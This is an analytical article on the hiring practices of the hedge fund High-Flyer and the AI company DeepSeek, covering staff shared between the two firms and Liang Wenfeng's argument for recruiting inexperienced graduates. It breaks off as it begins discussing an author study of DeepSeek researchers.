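# Hiring at High-Flyer and DeepSeek: young graduates, shared staff and Liang Wenfeng's case against experience

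## How High-Flyer recruited before DeepSeek, 2015–2022

High-Flyer (Huanfang in Chinese) is a quantitative hedge fund, or quant fund, in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It trades by computer models instead of human judgement of each trade. Its co-founder Liang Wenfeng started the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund as a backer, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. Both companies have a reputation for hiring young people with little experience. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business, Yu Lili wrote that people inside the fund credited its growth partly to recruits who were "inexperienced but have potential", and that they expected the same approach to work in AI. Most of the evidence on how the fund hired comes from Liang and its chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe,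 though their statements can be compared with some press reporting and one court case.

Liang set up High-Flyer with Xu Jin and Zheng Dawei, two engineers from his time at Zhejiang University. The three had begun trading as students during the global financial crisis, according to Bloomberg's May 2020 article *Billions Going to China's Quants Takes Fight to Global Funds*. Accounts date the fund to either 2015 or 2016, probably because it has two main legal entities. According to High-Flyer's website, China's fund industry association has regulated one since 2015 and the other since 2016. The fund added an AI research company, High-Flyer AI, in 2019, and by 2021 it had built two AI computing clusters, Fire-Flyer I and II, the second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Its assets grew from 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in Bloomberg's 2020 article to more than 100 billion yuan in 2021, by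 Yu's account.

### A fund without Wall Street alumni

Quant trading came to China from the United States, and so did most of the people who started the leading Chinese funds. Their opportunity came in April 2010, when the launch of stock-index futures gave investors in China their first tool for hedging against a fall in the whole market. Wang Chen, who worked at the American hedge fund Millennium, left Wall Street that year with a colleague, and the two founded Ubiquant in Beijing in 2012, according to Wang Yulu's newspaper profile *九坤投资王琛* (2022). Qiu Huiming of Minghong, China's biggest quant fund in 2020, had also worked at Millennium. The founder of Ruitian, a Shanghai fund, came from Citadel. WizardQuant, founded in Zhuhai in 2014, told students in its 2016 campus recruitment notice, *宽德科技2016年校园招聘简章*, that its partners came from Citadel, SAC, BNP Paribas and similar firms and that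 each had over ten years in the business.

High-Flyer's founders had no such background. Xu Jin had worked on visual navigation for China's Jade Rabbit lunar rover during his doctoral studies. Liang held a master's degree in information and communication engineering and had opened a small investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013, according to Lazarus (2025) in the Fortune profile *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*. Yu called High-Flyer the only exception among China's top quant funds. In a June 2020 interview, which the newsletter Pekingnology later translated as *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, Lu said only that most domestic funds had founders or technical teams with a background at mature overseas institutions, while High-Flyer's team was "fully localized". Lu has a master's degree from the London School of Economics, so "fully localized"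 must refer to where people had worked, not where they had studied.

Learning the trade at home led to mistakes. Around 2016, while the fund was working out how to use machine learning, it was burning through motherboards and buying the wrong types of servers, which Lu described to Bloomberg as "silly mistakes". An engineer from an established American fund would presumably have avoided some of them, but they did not hold the fund back for long. It placed its first trade from a deep-learning model in October 2016 and moved its trading over to such models in 2017, and one data provider ranked it first among Chinese stock hedge funds for 2019.

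### Whom the fund hired

Liang gave the fullest description of the fund's hiring in May 2023. He told Yu that new graduates and people one or two years out of their degrees filled most of the core technical posts, and that the core team, himself included, had started with no experience of quantitative trading. He said the fund hired this way because basic ability and creativity matter more than experience in the long run. He gave no figures, and because he was also recruiting for DeepSeek at the time, he had some interest in presenting the fund as a place where young people could get important work early.

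Liang's most concrete example comes from sales. The fund's two main salespeople were both new to the industry when they joined. One had worked in foreign trade, dealing in German machinery, and the other had written back-end software for a brokerage. Liang said they achieved nothing in their first year and began to get results in their second. High-Flyer set them no sales quotas and paid no commission at the start. Instead, it encouraged them to widen their circle of contacts, expecting that clients would come to trust them. Liang said High-Flyer might now be the only large private fund able to concentrate on selling directly to investors. Hiring this way meant that High-Flyer had to wait a year for results. But Liang picked these two examples because they turned out well, and he did not mention any recruits who failed.

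High-Flyer's technical staff were also "inexperienced" only in a narrow sense. On its website, the fund lists its strategy and development teams' gold and silver medals in the mathematics, physics and informatics olympiads, gold medals in the ACM university programming contest, and doctorates in fields such as topology and cybernetics. It also mentions "leaders in the field of AI", who would already have had some experience in that field. These people may have known nothing about markets, but the fund was choosing them from a very small and heavily tested group.

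Lu named aggressive recruitment of AI talent as one of High-Flyer's two main projects between 2018 and 2020. Bloomberg reported in May 2020 that the fund had spent the previous 24 months trying to hire deep-learning scientists at salaries of up to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000), which a recruitment consultancy placed among the top fifth of offers in the market. The posts filled slowly because Tencent and Alibaba wanted the same people. The 2 million yuan was the maximum for one kind of specialist in those two years, though it is often cited as the fund's general rate of pay. It is also unclear how much experience the posts required, since a new PhD in deep learning could have qualified.

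Headcounts from the period are rough. Bloomberg counted 60 engineers and data scientists in May 2020. In an interview published that June, Lu said the team had 120 people, more than half of them in AI, IT or research, which is consistent with Bloomberg's count. By 2021 the investment and research team had grown to about 160, according to eFinancialCareers' *The Chinese quant funds on a hiring spree*. None of these counts separates graduates from experienced staff, so they can't be used to check Liang's "mainly".

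How the fund organised its work may explain why it could use beginners. Many investment firms give a portfolio manager money to invest and judge the manager by the result. High-Flyer had no such managers, Lu said. It split the making of a strategy into stages: finding signals in the data, processing the data, training neural networks to predict price changes, assembling a portfolio from the predictions, controlling its risk, and running the computers. Teams worked on the stages together. A recruit who was very good at training neural networks could therefore be useful quite soon, without having a complete trading strategy or even knowing what one looked like.

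### The graduate market of 2021

In 2021 conditions for hiring graduates were unusually good, and High-Flyer was one of several funds to benefit. Bloomberg's *China's hedge funds are trying to outcompete Wall Street* (2021) put assets at Chinese quant funds at more than 1 trillion yuan, ten times the level four years before. The pandemic had also stopped many students from taking up places abroad. Lu told Bloomberg that High-Flyer had hired about 10 researchers over the previous year, many of whom had given up overseas studies. This is the best outside support for Liang's account, although it too rests on the word of a High-Flyer executive, and it covers only a small number of people. High-Flyer's team grew from about 120 to about 160 in roughly the same period, so even allowing for differences in who was counted, it must have hired others, whose backgrounds are unknown.

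Ubiquant recruited in much the same way, and more visibly. It managed $8 billion to High-Flyer's $10 billion or more, and had hired about 10 fresh graduates the year before. It offered the best of them up to $300,000 a year, three times the usual starting salary on Wall Street and slightly more than High-Flyer's top offer to deep-learning scientists. It also adapted its recruitment to the pandemic by offering one-year internships to students who had put off going abroad. One intern, a Peking University graduate, stayed on and gave up a place at Johns Hopkins. Wang Chen told Bloomberg that once such students leave the country they have more options, and a Chinese fund then has to compete with global companies for them.

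Like High-Flyer, WizardQuant was willing to overlook inexperience. In a 2016 notice, it invited top students at every level from bachelor's to doctorate and promised to train fresh graduates. It told students in another notice that experience in finance was not required. WizardQuant's partners were Wall Street veterans, so a fund's willingness to hire beginners plainly did not depend on its leaders having started out without experience.

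These funds all had a commercial reason to hire graduates. Eric Zhu, a recruiter at Morgan McKinley in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that quant funds had faced a persistent shortage of new talent since 2018, and that people who could already develop good strategies were hard to hire because they would rather trade for themselves. If so, a growing fund would hire promising graduates whatever it believed about experience, which makes High-Flyer's hiring in 2021 weak evidence of a distinctive philosophy.

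High-Flyer does look unusual in that its graduates worked under people who had taught themselves the business, while graduates at Ubiquant, Minghong and WizardQuant worked under people who had learned it at American or European institutions. Ubiquant was also openly recruiting senior staff. Wang said he had offered some experienced hires $1 million a year and was growing more comfortable with poaching from global firms. High-Flyer may have filled a larger share of its core posts with graduates than its rivals did, as Liang implied, but there are no published figures to compare.

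### Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking universities

There is little evidence for the more specific claim that High-Flyer itself preferred graduates of three elite universities: Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking. The evidence also differs by university.

Zhejiang University has the strongest link to High-Flyer, through the firm's leaders. The three founders studied there, and Lu took his bachelor's degree there. This shows where a group of friends met and perhaps whom they trusted to run the company, but not where the fund found its researchers. Still, a Hangzhou firm led by four Zhejiang alumni is very unlikely to have ignored the leading university in its own city.

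At least one named High-Flyer recruit came from Peking University. Shangyan Zhou graduated in 2020 and spent three years at High-Flyer before moving to DeepSeek, according to eFinancialCareers' *Deepseek's Liang Wenfeng hires graduates over "AI Wizards"*. The dates suggest that Zhou joined the fund straight from university, as Liang described. The article also says the company "likes to hire from Peking University", which probably contributes to the wider claim, but it is referring to DeepSeek, and the other Peking graduates it names are also DeepSeek hires.

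The evidence that the fund favoured Tsinghua graduates is even weaker. Bloomberg's articles from 2020 and 2021 name no Tsinghua graduate at High-Flyer, and the Tsinghua connections recorded in those years belong to competitors: Ubiquant had its office near the campus, and WizardQuant had a research centre in the university's science park. High-Flyer advertises medals and doctorates on its website but names no university. Some of those medallists very likely did study at Tsinghua or Peking University, which attract many of China's olympiad winners. But the fund could have hired them for their medals without favouring either university, and no public evidence shows whether it did.

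### Yang Yunhao

Yang Yunhao's hiring doesn't fit this pattern easily. Before he went to High-Flyer, he was head of high-frequency trading strategy at Ruitian, in charge of models that trade very rapidly on small price movements. He was the sort of proven strategist Eric Zhu had described as hard to hire.

Ruitian responded by suing High-Flyer over possible "infringement on technology secrets", eFinancialCareers reported in March 2023. Ruitian and Yang were also fighting over his agreement not to work for competitors for a year after leaving. A Shanghai court held that Yang had not broken the agreement and ordered Ruitian to pay him 3.45 million yuan. That May, Bloomberg's *China Hedge Fund Loses Case Against Top Quant Who Joined Rival* (2023) reported that the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court had upheld the award, worth about $495,000, and rejected Ruitian's other requests. The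 appeal court also overturned an earlier order that Yang pay Ruitian 4 million yuan for breach of contract, according to Hedgeweek's *Ruitian loses court battle with former trader*. The orders described by the two outlets all concern money between Yang and Ruitian, and neither outlet mentions a separate finding on whether any code or strategy had changed hands, though both presented the outcome as a defeat for Ruitian's claim about its secrets.

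*Employment 2025*, a guide for lawyers by Linda Liang, Ai Luo and colleagues (2025), discusses a dispute between a leading Chinese quant fund and its former trading strategist. It names neither side, but the details match Yang's case, including a counterclaim of just over 4 million yuan. The fund stopped paying the strategist's non-compete compensation from the second month. After more than three months without payment, he gave notice that the agreement was over, and the final judgment accepted that it was. He won even though the first court found that his new employer, which had registered as an IT developer, competed with the fund. The court based that finding partly on the fact that an affiliate of the new employer was a direct rival, and partly on the fact that the strategist was researching quantitative strategy at both firms.

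If this was Yang's case, High-Flyer's side hired him for his experience, to do what he had already been doing for a competitor. In the interview with Yu, published in the same month as the appeal ruling came to light, Liang said that High-Flyer did not "intentionally avoid people with experience" and that ability simply mattered more. Yang's appointment is consistent with that statement, but so is almost any other, including those at Ubiquant, where Wang Chen was courting new graduates and million-dollar veterans at the same time.

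## Which staff High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared, 2023–2026

Liang began hiring for a new AI project in late 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and for several months the project had no company of its own. High-Flyer announced it on April 11, 2023, and named it DeepSeek in May. That month Liang told Yu that a first team was in place but he needed more people, and that High-Flyer would second (temporarily lend) some of its own staff early on because the new company was short-staffed. DeepSeek completed registration in July, according to China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026).

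Liang was describing a plan. He gave no names or numbers and did not say when the loans would end. People can also link two firms without being seconded, by moving permanently from one to the other, working for both at once, or just sharing a boss and an office. The evidence for each of these differs, and most of it is limited.

DeepSeek did not exist as a company until July 2023, so anyone Liang hired for the project before then presumably signed a contract with High-Flyer or one of its affiliates. They could truthfully say they came from High-Flyer even if they had never worked on trading.

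### Why the fund had people to lend

Unlike most hedge funds, High-Flyer could staff a project to train large language models because it had gone much further into AI than trading required. Liang told Yu that quantitative investing alone needed only a few graphics cards, but that the fund had done a lot of research outside it. He said many members of the original team had worked on AI and tried other fields before they succeeded in finance, and that the fund had since recruited deep-learning scientists. Venture capital firms were wary of paying for research in 2023, but Liang said High-Flyer already had computing power and "a team of engineers".

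*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) documents the engineers' work on Fire-Flyer II, the larger of the fund's two clusters. It had about 1,250 machines with eight A100 chips each, and nearly 200 storage servers. Instead of buying Nvidia's ready-made DGX systems, the engineers used a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots. Each machine had about 83% of a DGX system's performance at 60% of the price. To make up for the cheaper hardware, they wrote their own software to combine results from many chips, split a model across them, store and deliver data, and schedule jobs and restart them after a failure.

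Training a large language model raises the same problems. One run can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks, and hardware failures are common. An engineer who had kept Fire-Flyer II running would have been useful to DeepSeek immediately, even without having worked on language models.

From its first month, DeepSeek also used newcomers for work that nobody from High-Flyer was ready to do. Chi Yu, a first-year doctoral student, joined as a research intern in July 2023 after three interviews and a written test. He told China Newsweek that nobody at DeepSeek had yet worked on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results, and that Liang asked Chi to teach him. Chi built the first version of the company's reinforcement-learning infrastructure, and Liang then assigned more researchers to it.

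### Permanent moves

Very few named people have a documented career at High-Flyer before DeepSeek. The clearest case is Shangyan Zhou, the Peking University graduate who moved from the fund to DeepSeek in about 2023.

Ruan Chong, who worked on DeepSeek's models for images and text and has since left, is probably another. *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a long report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Trivium China's *DeepSeek runs a radically different AI lab* (2026) dates to April 1, 2026, describes Ruan as a member "since the Huanfang (High-Flyer) era". That description doesn't specify a year or a job, so Ruan may have spent years at the fund or joined in the winter of 2022–23 specifically to work on language models.

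It is less clear whether Luo Fuli worked at High-Flyer before joining DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined who wrote five DeepSeek papers. They found 31 people, including Luo, who were credited on all five, and called them the "Key Team". This places Luo among DeepSeek's researchers by January 2024, when the first of the papers came out, but it is not evidence of an earlier job at High-Flyer.

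### Comparing the cluster's engineers with the key team

The engineers who built and ran the clusters are the group most likely to have come from the fund. One rough way to look for them is to compare the Fire-Flyer paper's author list with the key team. Of the paper's 52 authors, 12 are also among the 31 people on the key team: Xiao Bi, Chengqi Deng, Kai Dong, Qiushi Du, Wenjun Gao, Kang Guan, Jiashi Li, Wenfeng Liang, Yaohui Wang, Yanhong Xu, Liyue Zhang and Chenggang Zhao. Without Liang, that is 11 of the other 30, or a little over a third. At least six more Fire-Flyer authors, including Guanting Chen and Shengfeng Ye, also co-wrote DeepSeek model papers, according to Zegart and Johnston's study.

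Some of the people who worked on the cluster therefore also built the models. But a matching name does not show that someone worked for High-Flyer before DeepSeek existed. An and colleagues published in August 2024, more than a year after DeepSeek's registration, and all 52 are listed under the name DeepSeek-AI, with an address in Beijing. The paper gives no start dates or previous employers, and it lists authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who built the cluster in 2021. An and colleagues wrote of "our" cluster and of experience built up over years, but a company can write that way about equipment it has inherited. They also analysed a year of hardware failures, most of which would have happened after DeepSeek's founding, so someone who joined in the second half of 2023 could easily have been listed as an author.

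Everyone in the key team was an author of the first model paper in January 2024, so the 11 engineers must have been working with DeepSeek within about six months of its registration. That timing would fit engineers who came from the fund, but it would also fit new recruits who joined when Chi did.

Comparing the names on the Fire-Flyer paper with the key team is an unreliable way to identify shared staff. It misses Zhou, who appears only on the paper, and Ruan, who appears only in the key team. Apart from Liang, they are the only two people whom there is specific reason to place at High-Flyer.

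### Loans and people working for both firms

The only evidence that High-Flyer lent staff to DeepSeek is Liang's remark in May 2023. Neither firm has publicly named anyone on loan. It is unknown whether the people High-Flyer lent went back or stayed at DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot distinguish an indefinite loan from a permanent move.

The claim that people worked for both firms comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Its analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (January 2025) that High-Flyer and DeepSeek "often share resources, both human and computational". If they were right, the sharing had continued well past the "early stage" that Liang spoke of. But the sentence gives no names or numbers, and it could refer to staff on loan as easily as to people with two jobs.

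The same analysts wrote that the two firms shared their chips and used them for trading and research as well as for training and running AI models. This makes it very plausible that some staff worked for both firms, since an engineer who repairs a shared machine is working for both, whichever firm employs them. The sharing is much weaker evidence that researchers were designing language models and trading strategies at the same time.

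Headcounts are a further hint that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared staff. Zegart and Johnston counted 86 authors on DeepSeek's first model paper and another 53 people credited separately for business, compliance, data annotation and design work. That makes 139 contributors about six months after DeepSeek was registered, many for a company that was still short of staff the previous May. The December 2024 paper on its V3 model had 197 authors, but a month later Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's staff at about 150.

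Some of those authors may have been on High-Flyer's payroll, but interns and people who had left could also account for much of the gap, and the figure of 150 was only an outside estimate. Neither firm has published a staff list that would settle the question. The overlap could have been a handful of people or several dozen.

### Management and premises

Liang is the clearest case of someone with a role in both firms. He still controls High-Flyer and closely manages DeepSeek. DeepSeek has no second-in-command, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*, and its research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else. He attends every team's meetings. China Newsweek reported that he often travelled between DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou and Beijing.

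High-Flyer has its own chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, who still held the post in October 2026, according to Feng Yuchen's *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026). Liang Wenfeng is therefore at the top of both firms, but they do not share all of their management.

Feng reported that three other senior figures from High-Flyer, Zheng Dawei, Li Huan and Chen Zhe, together held about 9.5% of DeepSeek through a holding company. Zheng and Li had jointly led the fund's AI work, and Chen was its chief strategist. Their stakes are not evidence that any of them worked for DeepSeek or helped to set it up.

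According to a visitor's notes from June 2026, DeepSeek had until recently worked out of High-Flyer's offices. This most likely refers to Hangzhou, where both firms have their headquarters, and may not apply to DeepSeek's staff in Beijing. Sharing an office would have made it easy for one firm to borrow the other's staff for an afternoon without a secondment, and such help would not appear in public records.

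### The outside investment of 2026

Before 2026, all of DeepSeek's research money came from High-Flyer, according to Manfang (2026), in *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿*. A High-Flyer partnership then held 99% of DeepSeek and Liang personally held 1%, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Liang Wenfeng*. On April 27, 2026, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang took up the entire increase. His direct stake rose to 34%, and his total stake, including his holdings through High-Flyer companies, rose to about 84%.

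Outside investors followed in June, when DeepSeek closed a first round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including around 20 billion from Liang, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). In July Fortune (2026) still described DeepSeek as owned by High-Flyer, though this was becoming less accurate. By November a second round had brought the registered capital to 19.9 million yuan, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If the High-Flyer partnership neither bought nor sold in the meantime, its share had fallen from 99% to just under half.

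Liang kept control of DeepSeek when it took outside investment. Manfang reported that first-round investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, and that they received no votes in DeepSeek. The second round used a similar vehicle, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Liang gave up his direct place in it, but a company he controls still manages it, according to Zhidongxi's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek now depends much less on High-Flyer for money, but Liang still controls both firms.

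It is not known whether the investment also separated the two firms' staff. Reports on the two rounds cover shares, votes and valuations, and neither firm has announced an end to secondments or a division of shared teams. Liang's original reason for borrowing people has weakened. By spring 2026 DeepSeek had about 200 people and had outgrown the fund, according to *DeepSeek Before V4*. Caitongshe's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reported that DeepSeek said in June it was trying to at least double every department. A company of that size has little need to borrow researchers from a hedge fund, though the two may still share the engineers who maintain any machines they both use.

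## Liang Wenfeng's case for hiring without experience, 2023–2024

Liang has explained his views on hiring mainly to one journalist, Yu. By January 2025 he had given two media interviews and otherwise stayed mostly out of public view, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Yu conducted both for the Chinese outlet Waves. The first came out in May 2023, when DeepSeek had been named but had no models yet. By the second, in July 2024, its V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies, and Yu wanted to know what sort of people had built it.

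### Why experience should matter less

In 2023 Yu told Liang that some investors thought the right people for large language models might work only at labs such as OpenAI's and Facebook's, and asked whether he would go abroad to hire them. Liang answered that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people with experience. Over a longer period, he said, experience matters less than basic ability, creativity and a love of the work. He thought plenty of people in China had those qualities, so he saw no need to recruit from American labs.

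When Yu pressed him for a reason, Liang said that people with experience say straight away how to solve a problem, while people without it have to try things repeatedly and end up with a solution that fits the present situation. He presumably meant that an established answer suits the conditions in which people learned it and may be wrong once those conditions change.

Hiring without experience works best in a field that is changing quickly. In a settled field, a newcomer can spend months rediscovering what a veteran could have explained quickly, as High-Flyer did when it bought the wrong servers. Language models in 2023 were somewhere in between. Liang thought anyone could reproduce existing models cheaply from published papers and code, and experienced people would have saved time on that work. He was more interested in questions nobody had answered, where there was little relevant experience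 to hire. But he also said DeepSeek would replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 while studying it, so by his own reasoning veterans would have been useful for part of the work.

In 2024 Liang also argued that innovation needs confidence, and that young people have more of it. He said that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and big companies thought the gap was too wide and turned to applications instead. His argument is about age rather than experience, and he gave no evidence for it.

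Liang's view of the job market is more persuasive. He told Yu that people underestimated China's best researchers because so few companies gave them hard problems. If so, a company that offered such problems could hire people whose ability others had missed. He said that none of the V2 team had come back from overseas, and that if the world's top 50 people weren't in China, perhaps DeepSeek could train its own.

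### Conditions, imitators and the "moat"

In 2023 Liang told Yu that after choosing the right people, a company should also give them important work and manage them as little as possible, so that they have room to try things and fail. High-Flyer had no performance targets and no written statement of its culture, which he thought would get in the way of innovation. Instead, it recruited people who shared its values, and they learned from how managers made decisions.

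By 2024 Liang was describing similar arrangements at DeepSeek. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an English translation of the second interview, he said that the company generally didn't define roles in advance. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster's chips without approval and bring in any interested colleague. He called this entirely bottom-up, but added that the company allocated resources from the top once an idea showed promise.

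Liang seems to have kept to this approach. In a four-hour meeting in 2026, he reportedly said that assigned work should take up no more than half of people's time, leaving the rest free for them to use as they liked. He also reportedly said that they rarely worked overtime, partly because research needs a relaxed atmosphere and partly because DeepSeek took on few projects. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he had once said that a person can concentrate for six to eight hours a day. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) described the meeting as a session with staff, but the transcript opens with Liang welcoming investors.

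The copy of the transcript on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, has a note saying that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Bloomberg had not verified it either. The transcript is probably genuine, though, since people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Liang had suspended a funding deal partly out of frustration at online reports of what he had told investors.

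Liang thought rivals couldn't simply copy the hiring rule because it has to fit a company's culture and management. A company that recruits beginners must be able to judge the potential of people with no record and then help them develop. Liang said in 2023 that many had tried to imitate High-Flyer and none had succeeded. He didn't name any imitators, and he made the remark just after describing the fund's success in selling directly to investors. His claim would be hard to defend for quant funds in general, because Ubiquant was also hiring graduates and was nearly as big.

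In the second interview, Yu asked what protected DeepSeek if it published its methods for anyone to copy. Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, and that even OpenAI's hadn't stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's "moat" was its team, whose members grow through the work, build up know-how and form an organisation that can innovate. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that it helped attract researchers, who like to see others follow their work.

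Liang gives experience more weight when he describes DeepSeek's moat than when he explains its hiring. Know-how that colleagues build up over several years is experience, and it protects DeepSeek only if competitors can't easily get it elsewhere. Liang could reconcile the two arguments by saying that he objects only to habits learned at other companies. But then his own staff should become harder to replace with new graduates every year, and they can leave. According to the 2026 transcript, Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was DeepSeek's one core interest and its greatest challenge.

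### How DeepSeek chose people

Liang's best-known remark on hiring, made in a 2023 interview, was about recent graduates in core technical posts at High-Flyer. *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* (Jiang) and *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (Burleigh, 2025) both applied the interview to DeepSeek. Liang described DeepSeek's own staff a year after that interview, when he told Yu that V2 was the work of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and some people who had graduated a few years earlier.

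The most detailed outside account of how DeepSeek selected staff is Zhou Xinyu's reporting for the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English. A headhunter familiar with the company told Zhou that it hired people with at most three to five years' experience and often rejected outright anyone with more than eight. Outside collaborators said that competition results counted heavily and that anything below a gold medal usually ruled a candidate out. One team member's CV listed a degree from Peking University, three gold medals from the ACM university programming contest and six research papers.

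An upper limit on experience goes further than anything Liang said in the interviews, because it excludes some able candidates for being experienced. A headhunter who worked with DeepSeek defended the limit by saying that well-known veterans are burdened by past successes and afraid to fail. These comments are anonymous, and DeepSeek may have applied the limit less strictly than they suggest.

KrASIA's examples show that the company trusted beginners with serious work. Three core authors of DeepSeekMath, a mathematics research project, worked on it as doctoral interns. Many recruits had never trained a model, and some had no background in computer science. They included a physicist who had taught himself AI and an operations engineer who was a complete novice.

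Other Chinese AI startups tended to start with experienced staff. Wang Xiaochuan brought his core team from the search company Sogou to Baichuan, Jiang Daxin staffed Stepfun with former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia, and the founding team of 01.AI included people from Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance. But DeepSeek was not the only AI company to value potential over credentials. Aditya Ramesh of OpenAI said at a Beijing conference in 2024 that his company gave priority to people with high potential who might lack formal academic honours.

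DeepSeek regularly held recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities, according to Patel and colleagues. In its job advertisements, it promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. An insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek's salaries matched ByteDance's offers for research and development staff and often exceeded them. Patel and colleagues reported an allegation that promising candidates could get more than $1.3 million, over four times the most that High-Flyer had offered deep-learning scientists around 2020. Liang told Yu that many of his staff were more interested in research than in money, although these salaries meant they had little need to choose between the two.

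### Multi-head latent attention

The best example of Liang's approach is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its attention mechanism uses data about the earlier tokens to produce each new one. The model stores this data in the KV cache to avoid recalculating it, but the cache takes up a lot of memory and grows as a conversation gets longer. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version and recovers what it needs from that. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in the cache at about 93%. Together with other design changes, this cut the cost of running V2 to 1 yuan per million tokens, which Yu put at about a seventieth of the cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

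Liang told Yu that the idea began with one young researcher. After summarising how the main versions of attention had evolved, the researcher thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. Jiang reported that the company credited Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding with key innovations in the research, but Liang didn't say whether either of them had the original idea.

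This fits his argument about known answers quite well. Most Chinese companies were then building on the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model. An AI researcher told Yu that a proposal to change the attention mechanism would normally not get past the planning stage, because most people lacked the confidence to try. One engineer told 36Kr that competitors might replicate DeepSeek's method but would not have questioned the original assumptions.

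The researcher in Liang's example started by closely studying what others had done, and the idea would probably not have succeeded without the team and the chips, so the story doesn't show that ignorance is useful. Liang also chose an example that had worked. He has admitted that innovation is expensive and sometimes wasteful, but he hasn't said how many of his young researchers' ideas failed.

In a note to its translation of the interview, ChinaTalk argued that algorithms are unusual because sharp, ambitious people in their twenties can advance them, whereas making semiconductors takes a doctorate and years in industry. If that is right, Liang's case is stronger for people who design models than for those who run the machines. To run the machines, DeepSeek could draw on existing expertise at High-Flyer, which had assembled nearly 100 AI engineers by the time DeepSeek launched, according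 to KrASIA.

### Other explanations for DeepSeek's success

DeepSeek's young researchers had far more resources than most people their age. Patel and colleagues were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. High-Flyer funded the company, so no outside investor was pressing for quick results. By Liang's own reasoning, a startup that must show investors results within a year should hire experienced people, so his rivals may have made the right choice for their position.

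Liang answered in 2024 that more investment doesn't necessarily produce more innovation, or the big companies would already have all the innovation. That is a good reply to the view that money was enough, but it gives no reason to think his graduates could have managed without money.

Liang's own technical judgement is another possible explanation. Industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers told Yu that Liang was stronger than front-line researchers on technical details and could also make accurate high-level decisions. According to KrASIA, a proposal got practically unlimited computing power once Liang thought it promising. Inexperienced staff may have had the ideas, but Liang, who had spent 16 years building up High-Flyer's business, chose among them. With the same recruits but a leader with worse judgement, DeepSeek might have backed the wrong projects.

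Liang could reply that this is why the hiring rule doesn't work alone. In the 2026 transcript he played down his role, saying that he looked for consensus before acting and that his guidance had very limited effect. But he attends every team's meetings, so he probably has more influence than he claimed.

It is also debatable how inexperienced DeepSeek's recruits were. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney said in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) that many had worked on national-level AI projects at places such as Tsinghua's AIR lab and Peking University's Wang Xuan Institute. A fifth-year doctoral student may well have done more research than an engineer with five years on a product team. DeepSeek also reportedly turned away silver medallists, which makes it hard to believe Liang's description of his staff in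 the 2026 transcript as a random group of ordinary people.

Liang's better defence is that he always hired for basic ability, so strict selection simply applies that criterion. DeepSeek's results fit the claim that very able people can do excellent work without a long career behind them. But Liang also suggested that experience gets in the way, which this defence doesn't address. Testing that would require comparing equally able people with and without experience, and a company that rejects most veterans can't provide that comparison.

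Nearly all the evidence also comes from a company that succeeded. If other startups hired young medallists, left them alone and failed, their founders are unlikely to have given long interviews about it. Liang's case is slightly stronger because of when he gave the first interview. He was looking back on a success when he talked about High-Flyer, but he had chosen the same approach for DeepSeek before it released a single model, so he didn't invent the rule afterwards to explain V2. Even so, DeepSeek is only one success. When Yu asked whether the recruiting rule was one of the secrets of High-Flyer's rise, Liang said he couldn't call it a secret, only part of the fund's culture.

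By 2026 Liang appears to have given more weight to experience, at least the kind researchers gain from experiments. According to the transcript, he told investors that Chinese and American labs drew on much the same pool of people, but that China's researchers had fallen behind because a chip shortage gave them fewer chances to run experiments.

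## Who DeepSeek's researchers were, who left and who was hired next, 2025–2026

DeepSeek names its contributors in its papers, so outsiders can partly check what Liang said about them. Zegart and Johnston made the most thorough attempt. For their April 2025 study, they searched OpenAlex, an open database of publications, authors and institutions, for the 223 people named on five of these papers. They found 211, and recorded how much each had published, how often others had cited the work, and which institutions each had listed over the years.

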